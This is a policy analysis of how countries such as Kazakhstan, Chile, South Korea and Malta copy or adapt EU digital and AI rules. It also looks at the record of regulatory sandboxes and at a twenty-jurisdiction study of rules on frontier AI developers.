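Kazakhstan passed a binding AI law unusually early. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. Their final set of 74 documents excludes strategies that were not publicly accessible or not in English, and includes both the original and the update when a country had revised its strategy.

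They read each document for its goals, methods and principles, listed the recurring themes, and recorded which themes each document contained.

| Theme | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies emphasised legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. Governments agree much more about promoting AI than about making rules for it. Fifty-nine strategies aimed to make their countries leaders in AI, though it is hard to see how all of them could succeed.

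The method gives a single sentence about research the same weight as a whole chapter. It also leaves out strategies in other languages, which probably removes many countries in Latin America, Central Asia and French-speaking Africa. And it can miss any bill that a government is preparing but doesn't mention in its strategy.

Similar documents do not prove copying, as Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge. Two finance ministries could decide independently that their countries need more engineers. Faveri and Bhasin found a match between African national strategies and the African Union's, but the African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, more than a year after Rwanda's cabinet approved its policy. In some cases, the regional text may have followed the national ones.

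Rules that borrow European wording can still differ in content. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point out that the African Union's strategy shares some wording with the EU act but sorts risks into its own four groups: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. A Nigerian bill from 2023 calls for risk assessment without defining any risk levels.

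### Few legislatures have copied the AI Act

Chile is one of the countries that follow the EU's AI act more closely. Its government sent congress a bill in May 2024 that divides AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk, much as the EU act does. The Chamber of Deputies approved the bill in October 2025 and passed it to the Senate. Even this bill departs from the EU act by letting companies classify their own systems and launch products without a certificate.

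CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, found few other countries copying the European rules. Peru had two AI laws that echo the European approach, but analysts doubted that its government could enforce them. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in late 2024 after industry weakened some of its provisions. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Norway is adopting the EU act itself, but its case is different because it belongs to the European single market.

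South Korea adopted Europe's language on risk and transparency but not its heavy inspections before launch, and it caps fines at 30 million won, or about €21,000. Like South Korea, Kazakhstan adopted the parts of the European system that are easy to write into law and left out most of the provisions that make violations expensive.

CEPA gives several reasons why few governments have copied the EU's AI act. The act combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes, and even European lawyers find it hard to follow. It also arrived before international bodies had agreed on a common approach. Start-ups have to pay for documents and audits before they have sold anything. And many governments that readily agreed on the need to protect privacy expect AI to do more good than harm.

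Kazakhstan only partly fits Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast of which countries would copy the EU's AI Act. It has no large AI companies to object, but it has little need for rules compatible with Europe's. The EU is its largest trading partner but mainly buys oil, and an AI law does not help Kazakhstan sell oil. Imitation is therefore a more likely explanation for the copying than competition for European customers. Learning from the EU's experience can explain only part of it, because when Kazakhstan's parliament voted, the EU's bans had applied for less than a year and its high-risk rules did not yet apply.

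### When the original changes

The EU act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them (Euronews, 2025). EU governments gave final approval to the changes on 29 June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. The changes entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

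The EU's rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Kazakhstan copied the EU act in order to follow Europe, but its duties took effect almost two years before their European equivalents will.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which are also a problem for countries that copy the EU act. The act describes what a high-risk system must achieve, and the standards are supposed to tell companies how to achieve it. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. A legislature can copy the act's duty to manage risk, but it has no finished European standard for how to meet that duty. Kazakhstan's auditors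 have to work from general rules for information systems that date from 2018, with added checks on training data and prohibited functions.

Amendments also make the two texts diverge. The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Kazakhstan can respond fairly easily, because its ban on creating illegal content refers to other laws, and parliament could add such images there. Such references can be vague, but they spare Kazakhstan from having to amend its AI law, as a country that had copied the EU's list word for word would have to do.

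The changes matter less because they did not alter the substance of the EU act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them more cosmetic than real. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right, a country that copied the act does not need to rewrite much yet, but it has inherited the same problem. Kazakhstan's exposure is small because its fines are so low. A country that had also copied the large fines would now be enforcing rules that Europe itself was not ready to enforce.

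### The reward for copying the GDPR

Many countries had already copied Europe's rules on personal data, and they had a reason to do so that AI legislators lack. The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision declaring that another country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies can then send data there from Europe without further safeguards, so a call centre in an approved country can handle European customers' records much as one in Spain would.

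Adequacy decisions are usually said to increase digital trade by up to 14 percent. The figure comes from a 2023 study by Martina Ferracane and colleagues at the European University Institute, who compared trade between countries with and without such decisions. They also estimated that a decision cuts trade costs by up to 9 percent, and that approved countries trade more with one another. Both percentages are upper estimates, and the Commission has tended to assess close trading partners, whose digital trade with Europe might have grown anyway. Because few decisions exist, the figures are a poor forecast for any particular country, though the direction of the effect is reasonably well supported.

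Most developing countries have not received an EU adequacy decision, the reward for copying European data protection rules. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* counts 16 such decisions, only two of them for countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. The Commission added Brazil in January 2026. India, Kenya and South Africa had also adopted GDPR-style laws without obtaining a decision, and no country in sub-Saharan Africa had one. The EU had supported Kenya's bill and later presented it as a model.

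A country that copies European rules may still have to do more to win the European Commission's approval. Japan already had a data protection law, but it had to accept supplementary rules for data from Europe before the Commission would approve it.

### Did copying the GDPR harm Kenya?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that opposes much of the EU's digital regulation. Its funders have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have a direct interest in lighter rules. Its report also credits Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business with helping developing economies. This is a reason to check the report's claims, though it doesn't make them wrong.

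Kenya is one of ITIF's main examples. ITIF argues that light regulation before the GDPR helped produce nearly 3,500 technology ventures in sub-Saharan Africa and more than $1 billion of investment in start-ups between 2012 and 2018. In its view, Kenya could no longer present itself as a competitive data-driven economy after adopting its Data Protection Act in 2019.

ITIF compares Kenya before and after the act but gives little evidence from afterwards. It provides no later investment figure to compare with the earlier one, and it does not compare Kenya with a similar country that kept lighter rules. Its strongest specific complaint is that Kenya's open data website went offline, which it partly blames on a lack of money and unclear responsibility. ITIF also reports that in 2022, three years after the act, Kenya had more digital farming services than any other African country. The act may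 have slowed the growth of these services, but the report cannot show that it did.

ITIF also cites estimates that restrictions on data cut output by 9.1 percent in South Africa and 7.8 percent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR did not apply until May 2018, so copying it can hardly have caused these losses.

The GDPR has no general rule that data must stay in Europe, although ITIF also describes it as requiring companies to store data locally. It restricts transfers abroad, which can make local storage the easier choice, but ITIF's own report explains that companies can use standard contract clauses or binding rules within a corporate group to send data to a country without an adequacy decision. Kenya's act does let a minister require that some processing take place on servers in Kenya, on grounds such as the state's strategic interests. The GDPR has no such provision, so if that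 power has deterred cloud companies, the deterrent did not come from the GDPR.

The report is more convincing about the resources a regulator needs. Kenya's data protection authority reported a 76 percent gap between the resources it needed and those it had for 2022 to 2025. Egypt passed its data protection law in 2020 and still had no authority two years later. Cape Verde's regulator approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022, about five every working day, and fined nobody. Officials who spend their time on permits have little left for investigating abuse. Local design matters here too, because the GDPR does not require companies that use the standard clauses to get approval for each transfer. Rwanda's rule that companies need permission to store personal data abroad could create the same workload.

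### What a copier of the AI Act can gain

The most obvious benefit of copying European rules is a ready-made text. A ministry with few lawyers can start from definitions and a list of bans that European officials spent years negotiating, and can use the Commission's guidelines on them. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people also make sense in a country without an AI industry, because imported products can do both.

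Foreign companies may also prefer rules that they already know. Khamidullina and Greshnikov argue that clear regulation makes a country more predictable for investors. Copied rules are familiar only if they stay close to the original, and a loose copy can create extra work for companies. A company that has classified its product by its use for Europe must classify it again for Kazakhstan by the effects of a breakdown, and it cannot determine from its European paperwork whether it counts as an owner, a holder or neither.

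Access to the European market is the weakest argument for copying the AI Act. The act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so the Commission cannot exempt Kazakh companies on the grounds that Kazakhstan has a similar law. If a German bank relies on credit scores from a company in Almaty, that company may still have to comply with the EU act.

Okoro and Radeljić found the same for companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. Some would fall directly under the EU act. Others would face its requirements through contracts, when a European customer asked for test results or the right to inspect their records. The researchers recommend that such companies list their AI systems, work out which ones have a connection to Europe, and keep evidence of testing and human oversight. A company can do this without a domestic AI law. A government that wants to help exporters could pay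 for training and testing, at no cost to companies that sell only at home.

Okolo and Raji report critics' concern that copied European rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and powers of enforcement. Kazakhstan reduced this problem by adapting the rules and keeping fines low. But several of its changes benefit the police and other state bodies, which shows that adapting rules can also remove protections.

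### Pressure from Washington

Governments that follow Europe also have to consider the United States, which has begun to use trade agreements to limit its partners' digital rules. In the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade it signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to discriminate against American digital services or make companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business. Malaysia must also consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would jeopardise essential American interests. Cambodia signed an agreement with similar digital clauses on the same day.

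These promises do not forbid an AI law. Kazakhstan's labelling duty, for example, treats local and foreign companies alike, and the country's legislators chose not to require source code. A rule aimed at the largest AI developers would be riskier, because most of them are American and Washington could call it discriminatory even if it never mentioned nationality. The clause on source code could also complicate a law that required companies to open their models to inspection before sale.

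Argentina shows how the two sets of demands could conflict. It holds an EU adequacy decision, and in a framework with the United States announced in November 2025, it promised to recognise American data protection as adequate too. The EU's own adequacy decision for the United States covers only American companies that have joined a certification scheme, and transfers to other American companies need safeguards such as standard contract clauses. If Argentina lets European data flow on to uncertified American companies without such safeguards, the Commission could question whether Argentina still qualifies for its own adequacy decision.

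It is uncertain how long Washington can keep up this pressure. Partners signed the agreements largely to avoid or reduce tariffs, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers used to impose many of those tariffs did not authorise them. The president can still impose tariffs under other laws, so small exporters may still face the threat.

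## Malta's technology laws and the record of regulatory sandboxes

Malta's parliament passed three acts on blockchain in 2018, five years before the European Union adopted its own rules for crypto companies. Unlike Kazakhstan's parliament, it had no European law to copy. A blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin and other crypto-assets, is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company controls it. Malta has little more than half a million people, and its prime minister at the time, Joseph Muscat, hoped that clear rules would make it the "Blockchain Island".

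Eight years have passed since then, much longer than any AI law has been in force. Malta's acts therefore offer a rare chance to see what happens after a small state legislates to attract a digital industry.

### Three acts and a voluntary certificate

The *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act* (Parliament of Malta, 2018) created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) to support and regulate new technology. The Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act let the MDIA certify blockchain systems. The *Virtual Financial Assets Act* (Parliament of Malta, 2018), which came into force on 1 November 2018, required crypto exchanges, brokers and custodians to get a licence from the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA).

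Unlike the compulsory licence, the certificate was voluntary. A company that wanted one hired a systems auditor from the MDIA's approved list. The auditor examined the technology under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, as Business Today's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies* explains. For example, if a company kept property records on a blockchain, the auditor could check that the software did what the company told its customers it did.

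In 2019 Malta extended this approach to AI with an ethical framework and a certification programme. MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology* describes the programme as an option for developers who want to give users extra assurances. The programme came three years before Singapore's AI Verify and was more demanding because companies had to satisfy an outside auditor.

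A voluntary certificate is worth paying for only if customers or foreign regulators recognise it. The MDIA's chief executive told Camilleri Clarke, in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, that certification might become mandatory as European policy developed. Instead, according to the MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025, a new assessment framework has replaced the voluntary blockchain certificates, and the authority, which originally focused on certification, now has a much broader role.

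### From 180 companies to 15 licences

The record on licences is clearer. Most of the figures below come from the MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision* (2023). The regulator gave the January 2020 figures to the news site Lovin Malta.

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | 180 companies had given notice that they would operate in Malta |
| October 2019 | 89 had declared that they had stopped, and 34 planned to seek a licence |
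| January 2020 | 8 had formally applied, and none had a licence |
| August 2021 | 11 had licences |
| June 2023 | 32 had applied: 15 received licences, 14 withdrew or were unsuccessful, and 3 were waiting |

The act let companies already in Malta operate for a year without a licence, as long as they notified the MFSA and followed the rules as well as they could. Giving notice was easy, so the 180 notices were a poor measure of how many companies meant to stay. Of the 180 companies, 57 neither closed formally nor sought a licence, and the business registry later struck them off. Including these, 146 companies, or 81 percent, dropped out before the MFSA had decided on any application.

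Before granting a licence, the MFSA checked the reputation and competence of a company's owners and directors, traced the money behind the business and interviewed the person responsible for preventing money laundering. Applicants also had to go through a registered agent, a private firm that assessed them first. The new rules created work for these advisers faster than they built an industry. By early 2020 Malta had 21 agents for 26 companies still seeking a licence, according to MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop*.

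The MFSA regards the low numbers as a success because its standards filtered out companies with weak controls, including some applicants it forced to withdraw. Jean-Michel Azzopardi, who runs a cybersecurity company, makes a similar argument in WhosWho.mt's *VFA agent says biggest mistake was allowing Blockchain Island hype to rise*. He says a Maltese licence was valuable because it was hard to get, while other countries sold licences for €5,000 to €10,000 in under three months.

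This is a reasonable defence of the act as consumer protection, although companies could serve customers for the first year without passing the filter. The act attracted far less industry than politicians had promised. Only 15 companies got licences, at most one in twelve of the original 180, and just 11 of the 15 were active in June 2023. The MFSA put Malta's share of the world's licensed or registered crypto companies at less than 0.5 percent. That is still about 70 times Malta's share of the world's population, so the island did attract some business. Malta was also unlucky that crypto prices collapsed in 2022, the year after the first licences.

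### Binance, jobs and reputation

Binance made Malta's policy famous, but by February 2020 it had been largely outside that policy for nearly two years. Muscat welcomed the company, the world's largest crypto exchange, on Twitter in 2018, according to Crowdfund Insider. Binance never applied for a licence and set up only back-office work in Malta, according to MaltaToday. In February 2020 the MFSA announced that the company had no activity in Malta that required a licence, according to Malta Business Weekly's *70% of "Blockchain Island" firms have given up*.

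Other businesses that came to Malta also closed. A South Korean company opened an exchange there and closed it within a year. Omnitude, a blockchain company that had worked with the government on public transport, shut down and claimed it had been misled about funding. Counts of companies do not show how many people they employed, but businesses that close within months, or keep their main operations elsewhere, are unlikely to create many lasting jobs.

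The government's close association with particular companies made the failures more embarrassing. Palladium Exchange used an event with Muscat to launch a plan to raise €150 million, and later appeared on the MFSA's list of companies without a licence. Malta suffered worse damage in June 2021, when the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put it on its "grey list", where it stayed for a year. The task force was mainly concerned about tax crime and hidden company ownership rather than the blockchain laws. But a country with such problems took a considerable risk by advertising itself to an industry its own regulator considered high-risk.

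### What changed when European rules took over

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) became fully applicable on 30 December 2024. A company with a MiCA licence from one member state can serve customers throughout the EU. Companies could no longer operate under national licences after 30 June 2026. In a letter sent five days before that deadline, *VFA Licence and Transition to CASP under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Act* (2026), the MFSA told companies without a MiCA licence to stop accepting customers and wind down.

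MiCA reduced the crypto industry across Europe. Turner (2026), in *Europe's Crypto Reset Is Underway as Venga Joins the First Wave*, reports that the number of companies had fallen from about 3,000 registered to 244 authorised, and that Binance was winding down its EU services. Malta's high dropout rate looks less unusual beside these figures. Strict licensing may remove most crypto companies wherever a government introduces it.

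MiCA also made a Maltese licence far more useful, because it gave holders access to a market of about 450 million people. The large exchanges OKX and Crypto.com got their licences from Malta in January 2025, less than a month after the rules took full effect. The MFSA attributes its readiness to seven years of supervising crypto companies under a similar law. That is plausible, but Malta also offers foreign companies low effective taxes and English as an official language, so some of them might have come anyway.

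In a review published in July 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, found that the MFSA fully met expectations for staff and resources, largely met them for supervision, and only partially met them for authorisation. BusinessNow reported that several "material issues" were still unresolved when the MFSA granted the authorisation. Experience had given the regulator capable staff, but not all its decisions were sound. A small state that earns money from licences also has a reason to grant them quickly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that ESMA supervise crypto companies directly, which would remove much of Malta's advantage.

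In 2025 the government also gave the MDIA a new role as lead authority for the EU's AI Act and the country's single point of contact. The MDIA had 44 employees by the end of that year, up from 32 a year earlier. It says Malta was the first member state to publish national legislation fully implementing the act. Malta could move quickly partly because the agency already existed.

That benefit is smaller than ministers have claimed. In MDIA's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the economy minister described the EU's AI Act as setting requirements that Malta had already undertaken. But Malta's AI certification was voluntary, while the act imposes duties on companies whether or not they want a certificate, so a Maltese company that had not sought certification was no better prepared than one in Spain.

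Malta eventually benefited from starting early, mostly because the work trained its officials. The main commercial benefit came only after about six years, when the EU replaced Malta's law with a licence valid in a much larger market. Taiwan, Singapore, Rwanda and Kazakhstan do not belong to a union that could do the same for their AI rules, so they may gain skilled officials but can't count on access to a larger market.

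Luxembourg made a similar attempt with space mining. Its law of July 2017, the first of its kind in Europe, declares that companies can own resources they extract in space. The state also invested €12 million in Planetary Resources, an American company that planned to mine asteroids. The company ran short of money, a blockchain company bought its assets in 2018, and Luxembourg lost its investment. The law remains in force, and ispace, a Japanese company that builds lunar landers and rovers, has a European base in the country. No company yet mines asteroids commercially, so the law's value is largely untested. If the law turns out to be wrong, it will be easier to correct than the failed investment, because parliament can amend it at little expense.

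### How a company goes through a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox commits a government to much less than a new licensing system does. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) describes the example of MoneyMatch, a Malaysian company that sends money abroad for individuals and small businesses. Financial companies traditionally checked new customers' identities in person. That would be expensive for an online company without branches, so MoneyMatch applied to test another method in the central bank's sandbox.

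Sandbox applicants usually need a working product, and a good regulator also asks why they cannot test it under the ordinary rules. The central bank let MoneyMatch identify customers in a series of video calls, using another company's facial recognition software. This relaxed the rule on how the company checked identities, but MoneyMatch still had to know who its customers were.

During a test, regulators commonly limit how many customers a company may serve, how many transactions it may process or how much of its customers' money it may hold. If a company's identification software accepts forged documents, for instance, a cap keeps the losses small. Companies may also have to tell customers they are taking part in a trial and show that they can pay compensation.

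During the test, the company reports its results to the regulator. The test must have a time limit, because a company that stayed in a sandbox indefinitely would have a licence without meeting the requirements for one. Limits around the world range from two weeks to two years, most commonly one year. When the test ends, the company may receive full permission, change its product or close the service.

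MoneyMatch left the sandbox in June 2019 with approval to use its method. That December the central bank proposed rules on remote identification for the whole industry. The proposal matters more to the public than the approval, because a sandbox that gives permission only to its own participants leaves their competitors under the old rule.

### The British study of capital raised

Most claims about the success of sandboxes come from the regulators that run them. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) independently studied whether the United Kingdom's financial sandbox, widely regarded as the first, helped start-ups raise capital. Three of the four researchers worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

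The British regulator admitted 118 companies to its sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. It looked for companies that needed its help and had genuine innovations that would benefit British consumers. Each company got a case officer, who helped design its test and explained the rules.

The researchers compared companies that had already entered the sandbox with companies that would enter later. The regulator had picked promising companies, so comparing them with all others would have been misleading. In 2017, for example, the researchers could compare a start-up from the first group with one that joined in July 2018. Both eventually passed the same selection, but only the first had been through the sandbox by then. This part of the study covered 56 companies from 2014 to mid-2019.

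They also matched 54 sandbox companies with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

| Comparison | Change in capital raised | Change in the chance of raising any capital in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later entrants | About 15% more | Up 3.1 percentage points |
| Entrants and similar outsiders | About 15% more | Up 3.3 percentage points |

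The average chance of raising capital in a given quarter was 6.1 percent, so an increase of about 3 percentage points is a rise of roughly half. The researchers calculate that 15 percent more capital comes to about $700,000 on an average deal.

The two results seem inconsistent, because if companies raised money 50 percent more often in deals of the same size, total capital should rise by about 50 percent, not 15. The difference probably comes from the many quarters in which a company raised nothing. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the size of the estimate depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The effect was also positive under other statistical methods, so its direction is more reliable than the 15 percent figure.

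Selection also remains a problem. Comparing earlier and later entrants removes lasting differences in quality between companies, but not differences in timing. A start-up may apply to the sandbox when its product is nearly ready, which is also when it would look for investors. The researchers point out that companies were not already raising more money before they entered. This makes the timing explanation less likely, but a start-up could easily raise nothing until its product was ready and then attract investors with or without the sandbox. The matched comparison has a different weakness, because the researchers could match companies only on basic characteristics, while the regulator had read each applicant's plans.

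The effect was stronger for small and young companies, which investors know little about. Entrants also attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help from a case officer. Most of the increase came soon after entry, before a test could reveal much, which suggests that investors treated admission as an endorsement.

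If so, part of the gain may be money that investors would otherwise have given to companies outside the sandbox. The study assumes that one company's success does not reduce another's funding, so it cannot show whether the whole industry raised more. A later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), finds that entrants were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. Those are better signs of progress than funding alone, but the regulator chose the entrants, which may explain some of the difference.

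A small country may find the British result hard to repeat. British start-ups raised about 18 percent of the world's funding for financial technology over the previous decade, so many investors were there to notice the regulator's stamp of approval. The value of that stamp also depends on the regulator's reputation. A new agency in a country with few investors would have neither advantage, however well it ran the tests.

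### What happened in poorer countries

Governments copied the British model before anyone had measured its effects. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries, 52 of them announced by developing and emerging economies. This is close to policy spreading by imitation, and the World Bank acknowledges that some governments wanted to emulate their peers.

Some of these sandboxes solved a real problem. Thailand's central bank used one to test a common standard for payments by QR code. It admitted eight financial institutions in 2017, and five completed the test and were approved to offer the service to the public. By the end of 2019, more than 3.7 million merchants accepted payments through the national system, compared with 140,000 that accepted cards. The World Bank cautions that Thailand already had the payment system that the codes ran on. The sandbox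 settled a standard for using that system, which is much easier than creating a market.

In Kenya, the company Pezesha tested a website where investors could lend to small businesses. The capital markets regulator used the test to write guidelines for this kind of lending. A single applicant was useful because Kenya had no suitable rule for the service and the regulator needed evidence to write one.

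Other governments found no applicants ready to test and had to close their sandboxes. Mondato's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a consultancy article, reports that among developing countries only Bahrain, Indonesia and Thailand had enrolled more than ten companies. An article accompanied by CGAP and World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) warns that a sandbox may cost more than $1 million, or $200,000 per participant if there are five.

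Regulators who answered the survey were more positive. Half said live tests had led them to change regulations, 73 percent said the sandbox had improved their own skills, and 85 percent said it had helped them judge whether existing rules were suitable. But they were assessing their own programmes, and only 31 of the 62 regulators approached replied. Some told the World Bank that the useful part was talking to companies, which a regulator can do without a sandbox.

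The World Bank found too little evidence to say whether sandboxes improve competition or help more people use financial services. It concludes that a sandbox may not be worthwhile where there are few companies, because it takes staff away from other reforms. It also lists cheaper options, such as opening an innovation office to answer companies' questions or making an arrangement with one company at a time, much as Rwanda did with its first delivery drones.

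### Taiwan's statutes and Singapore's testing service

Li and Hsiung point out that Taiwan's two sandbox statutes, for financial technology and unmanned vehicles, can also cover products that use AI. Creating a sandbox by statute is useful when the rule blocking a product is also a statute, because a ministry cannot normally exempt a company from an act of parliament.

The vehicle act took effect on 1 June 2019 and covers cars, aircraft, ships and combinations of them. Shen, Chen and Tsai (2025), in *Technology and Outsourcing 2025*, explain that approved experiments are exempt from parts of the laws on road traffic, highways, aviation, shipping and telecommunications. Companies can test self-driving cars that need a person ready to take over and cars that need no person within a defined area.

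The difficulty comes when the experiment ends, because the vehicle must then comply with existing traffic law before it can operate normally. A company could run a driverless bus safely on one route for a year and still be unable to expand because traffic law is still written for buses with drivers. The transport ministry and the legislature would have to change the law first, and the company would have to pay its engineers while it waited.

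In Taiwan's financial sandbox, as in Kenya, the number of participants mattered less than whether the regulator used what it learned. In 2019 the financial regulator let two non-bank companies send migrant workers' wages abroad. The workers often struggled to visit a bank during opening hours, and some used illegal channels instead. Taiwan later created a permanent licence for this kind of service.

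Singapore's financial regulator also opened a sandbox in 2016. According to the World Bank, Singapore's authorities regard a sandbox as a last resort for companies that do not understand the rules, are unsure how they apply or cannot meet them at first. In the authorities' view, companies that can comply should apply for an ordinary licence.

The country's AI assurance sandbox is different because it relaxes no rules. It grew out of a trial in early 2025 in which 17 organisations using generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing companies. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a tool that summarises patient records leaves out allergies. A testing company would design a test for that failure, and both would learn how difficult it is to measure. The hospital would remain fully responsible under health and data protection law while using the tool.

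This makes Singapore's scheme closer to a testing service than to the British financial sandbox. It can improve a company's product and give testing companies work, but officials cannot learn from it whether a legal exemption would be safe. The British estimates are also a poor guide to its value, since part of the benefit in Britain came from guiding companies through financial regulation.

### When few companies apply and there is no rule to relax

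A sandbox in an economy with a young AI industry is likely to attract few applicants, and there may be no AI rules to exempt them from. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, for example, places no obligations on companies, so a sandbox could not exempt them from anything in it.

A sandbox can still relax requirements in other laws. The company in Taichung that sells software for finding lung cancer must comply with medical device rules whether or not it has duties under an AI law. The health ministry could let the company test an updated version in two hospitals for six months, with a radiologist also reading every scan. This trial would have a much clearer purpose than a general invitation to AI companies to innovate, because the ministry would learn how many cancers the software missed and whether the approval process for updates needed to change.

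A sandbox could also reduce uncertainty about rules that do not exist yet. While liability for the lung software is unsettled, the health ministry could agree in advance on how it would treat patients' claims during the test. This would help an insurer only if the ministry had the legal authority to make that promise and courts respected it.

Even Malta, after seven years with a specialist authority, has few sandbox participants. The MDIA's technology sandbox had ten active applications in 2025, and three participants left after completing their agreed work. Several EU member states asked the authority for presentations on its experience, and it advised the group drafting European rules for AI sandboxes. This influence abroad may benefit Malta more than the products its companies tested, but a country outside the EU would have no seat in that group.

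A government with few specialists can more easily justify one experiment on a known problem than a permanent sandbox. A ministry can choose one use of AI, such as reading medical scans, invite foreign suppliers if there are too few at home, and set a date for deciding whether to change the rule that restricts it. If no rule restricts that use, the ministry can pay for testing directly and save the cost of running an exemption scheme.

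## Laws on frontier developers in countries that host none

Malta's regulators could turn away a crypto exchange that wanted to operate on the island, but a frontier developer needs no such permission from most countries because it trains its models elsewhere and sells access over the internet. A deployer state that wants to reduce frontier risk by law must therefore impose a duty on a foreign company and find a way to make it comply. Few governments have done so, and most of the rules they have written for general-purpose AI apply to parties other than frontier developers.

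### What twenty jurisdictions have written

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked for rules on frontier developers in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions. None hosts a frontier developer under the paper's definition, which is based on the computing power used to train a model. The sample includes Taiwan, Singapore, Kenya and Chile, but also Germany, Japan, India and the United Kingdom, whose markets are much harder for a developer to ignore. It does not include Rwanda or Kazakhstan. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them.

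They read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and divided them into provisions, usually one for each section of a document. They then sorted the provisions into four areas:

- assessing risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society
- evaluating models, or verifying claims about them
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and monitoring for breaches
- reporting serious incidents.

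For each provision, the dataset records who bears the duty, whether it is binding and what happens if nobody performs it. It also records when a completed search of a jurisdiction found nothing in an area. A language model proposed the coding for about 80 percent of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. These counts measure how much governments have written, not how strict the rules are, because a long guideline can contain more provisions than a short statute.

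Some of the 136 provisions on evaluation require so little that a company could test its own model, decide the result was good enough and tell nobody. Ninety rely on self-assessment, while 30 provide for an independent assessor, sometimes as an alternative. Most name a kind of test without saying what result counts as a pass.

The prohibitions also contain little about frontier risk. Ninety of the 127 concern uses of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and only 24 concern what a system can do. The difference matters because a developer can test for a dangerous capability before release, but police can usually act against a forbidden use only after it happens.

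The entries for four of the smaller economies show how differently governments can cover the same areas.

| Jurisdiction | Risk assessment | Evaluation | Prohibitions | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Soft law: ministries classify risks | Unclear | Binding, in laws for particular sectors | None |
| Singapore | One voluntary provision | Voluntary testing guides | Some binding, including the election rules | Voluntary, with no threshold set |
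| Kenya | Duties on developers in a bill | A bill would have a regulator accredit auditors | Nothing binding | A promised channel that does not exist yet |
| Chile | In a bill | Four mandatory provisions in a bill | In a bill | None |

The study, a working draft, contradicts itself on whether Taiwan has an evaluation provision. Its summary table shows one, but the text lists Taiwan among four jurisdictions with none. The text is more likely to be right, since the total of sixteen jurisdictions with evaluation provisions is correct only if Taiwan is left out. The same error may explain why the number of jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas is sixteen in the abstract but fifteen in the conclusion.

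Kenya and Chile have drafted much tougher duties for developers than Taiwan or Singapore has, but neither has enacted them. Kenya's bill was still in committee in July 2026. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they expected Chile's bill to go no further in its present form, because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Brazil and Nigeria also have demanding bills that have not passed. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries with less AI industry may be more ambitious regulators, but say they cannot tell from their data. If so, the reason may simply be that these countries have fewer local companies to object, though writing a bill is also much easier than enforcing one.

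### South Korea's duty on developers

The most important contradiction in the draft concerns South Korea. The abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the section on evaluation says South Korea does, citing Article 30 of its AI law.

The abstract is probably right. In the official list of articles published by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the headings of the next two articles describe obligations, one for transparency and one for safety. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) also does not include Article 30 in its list of the duties the law places on companies.

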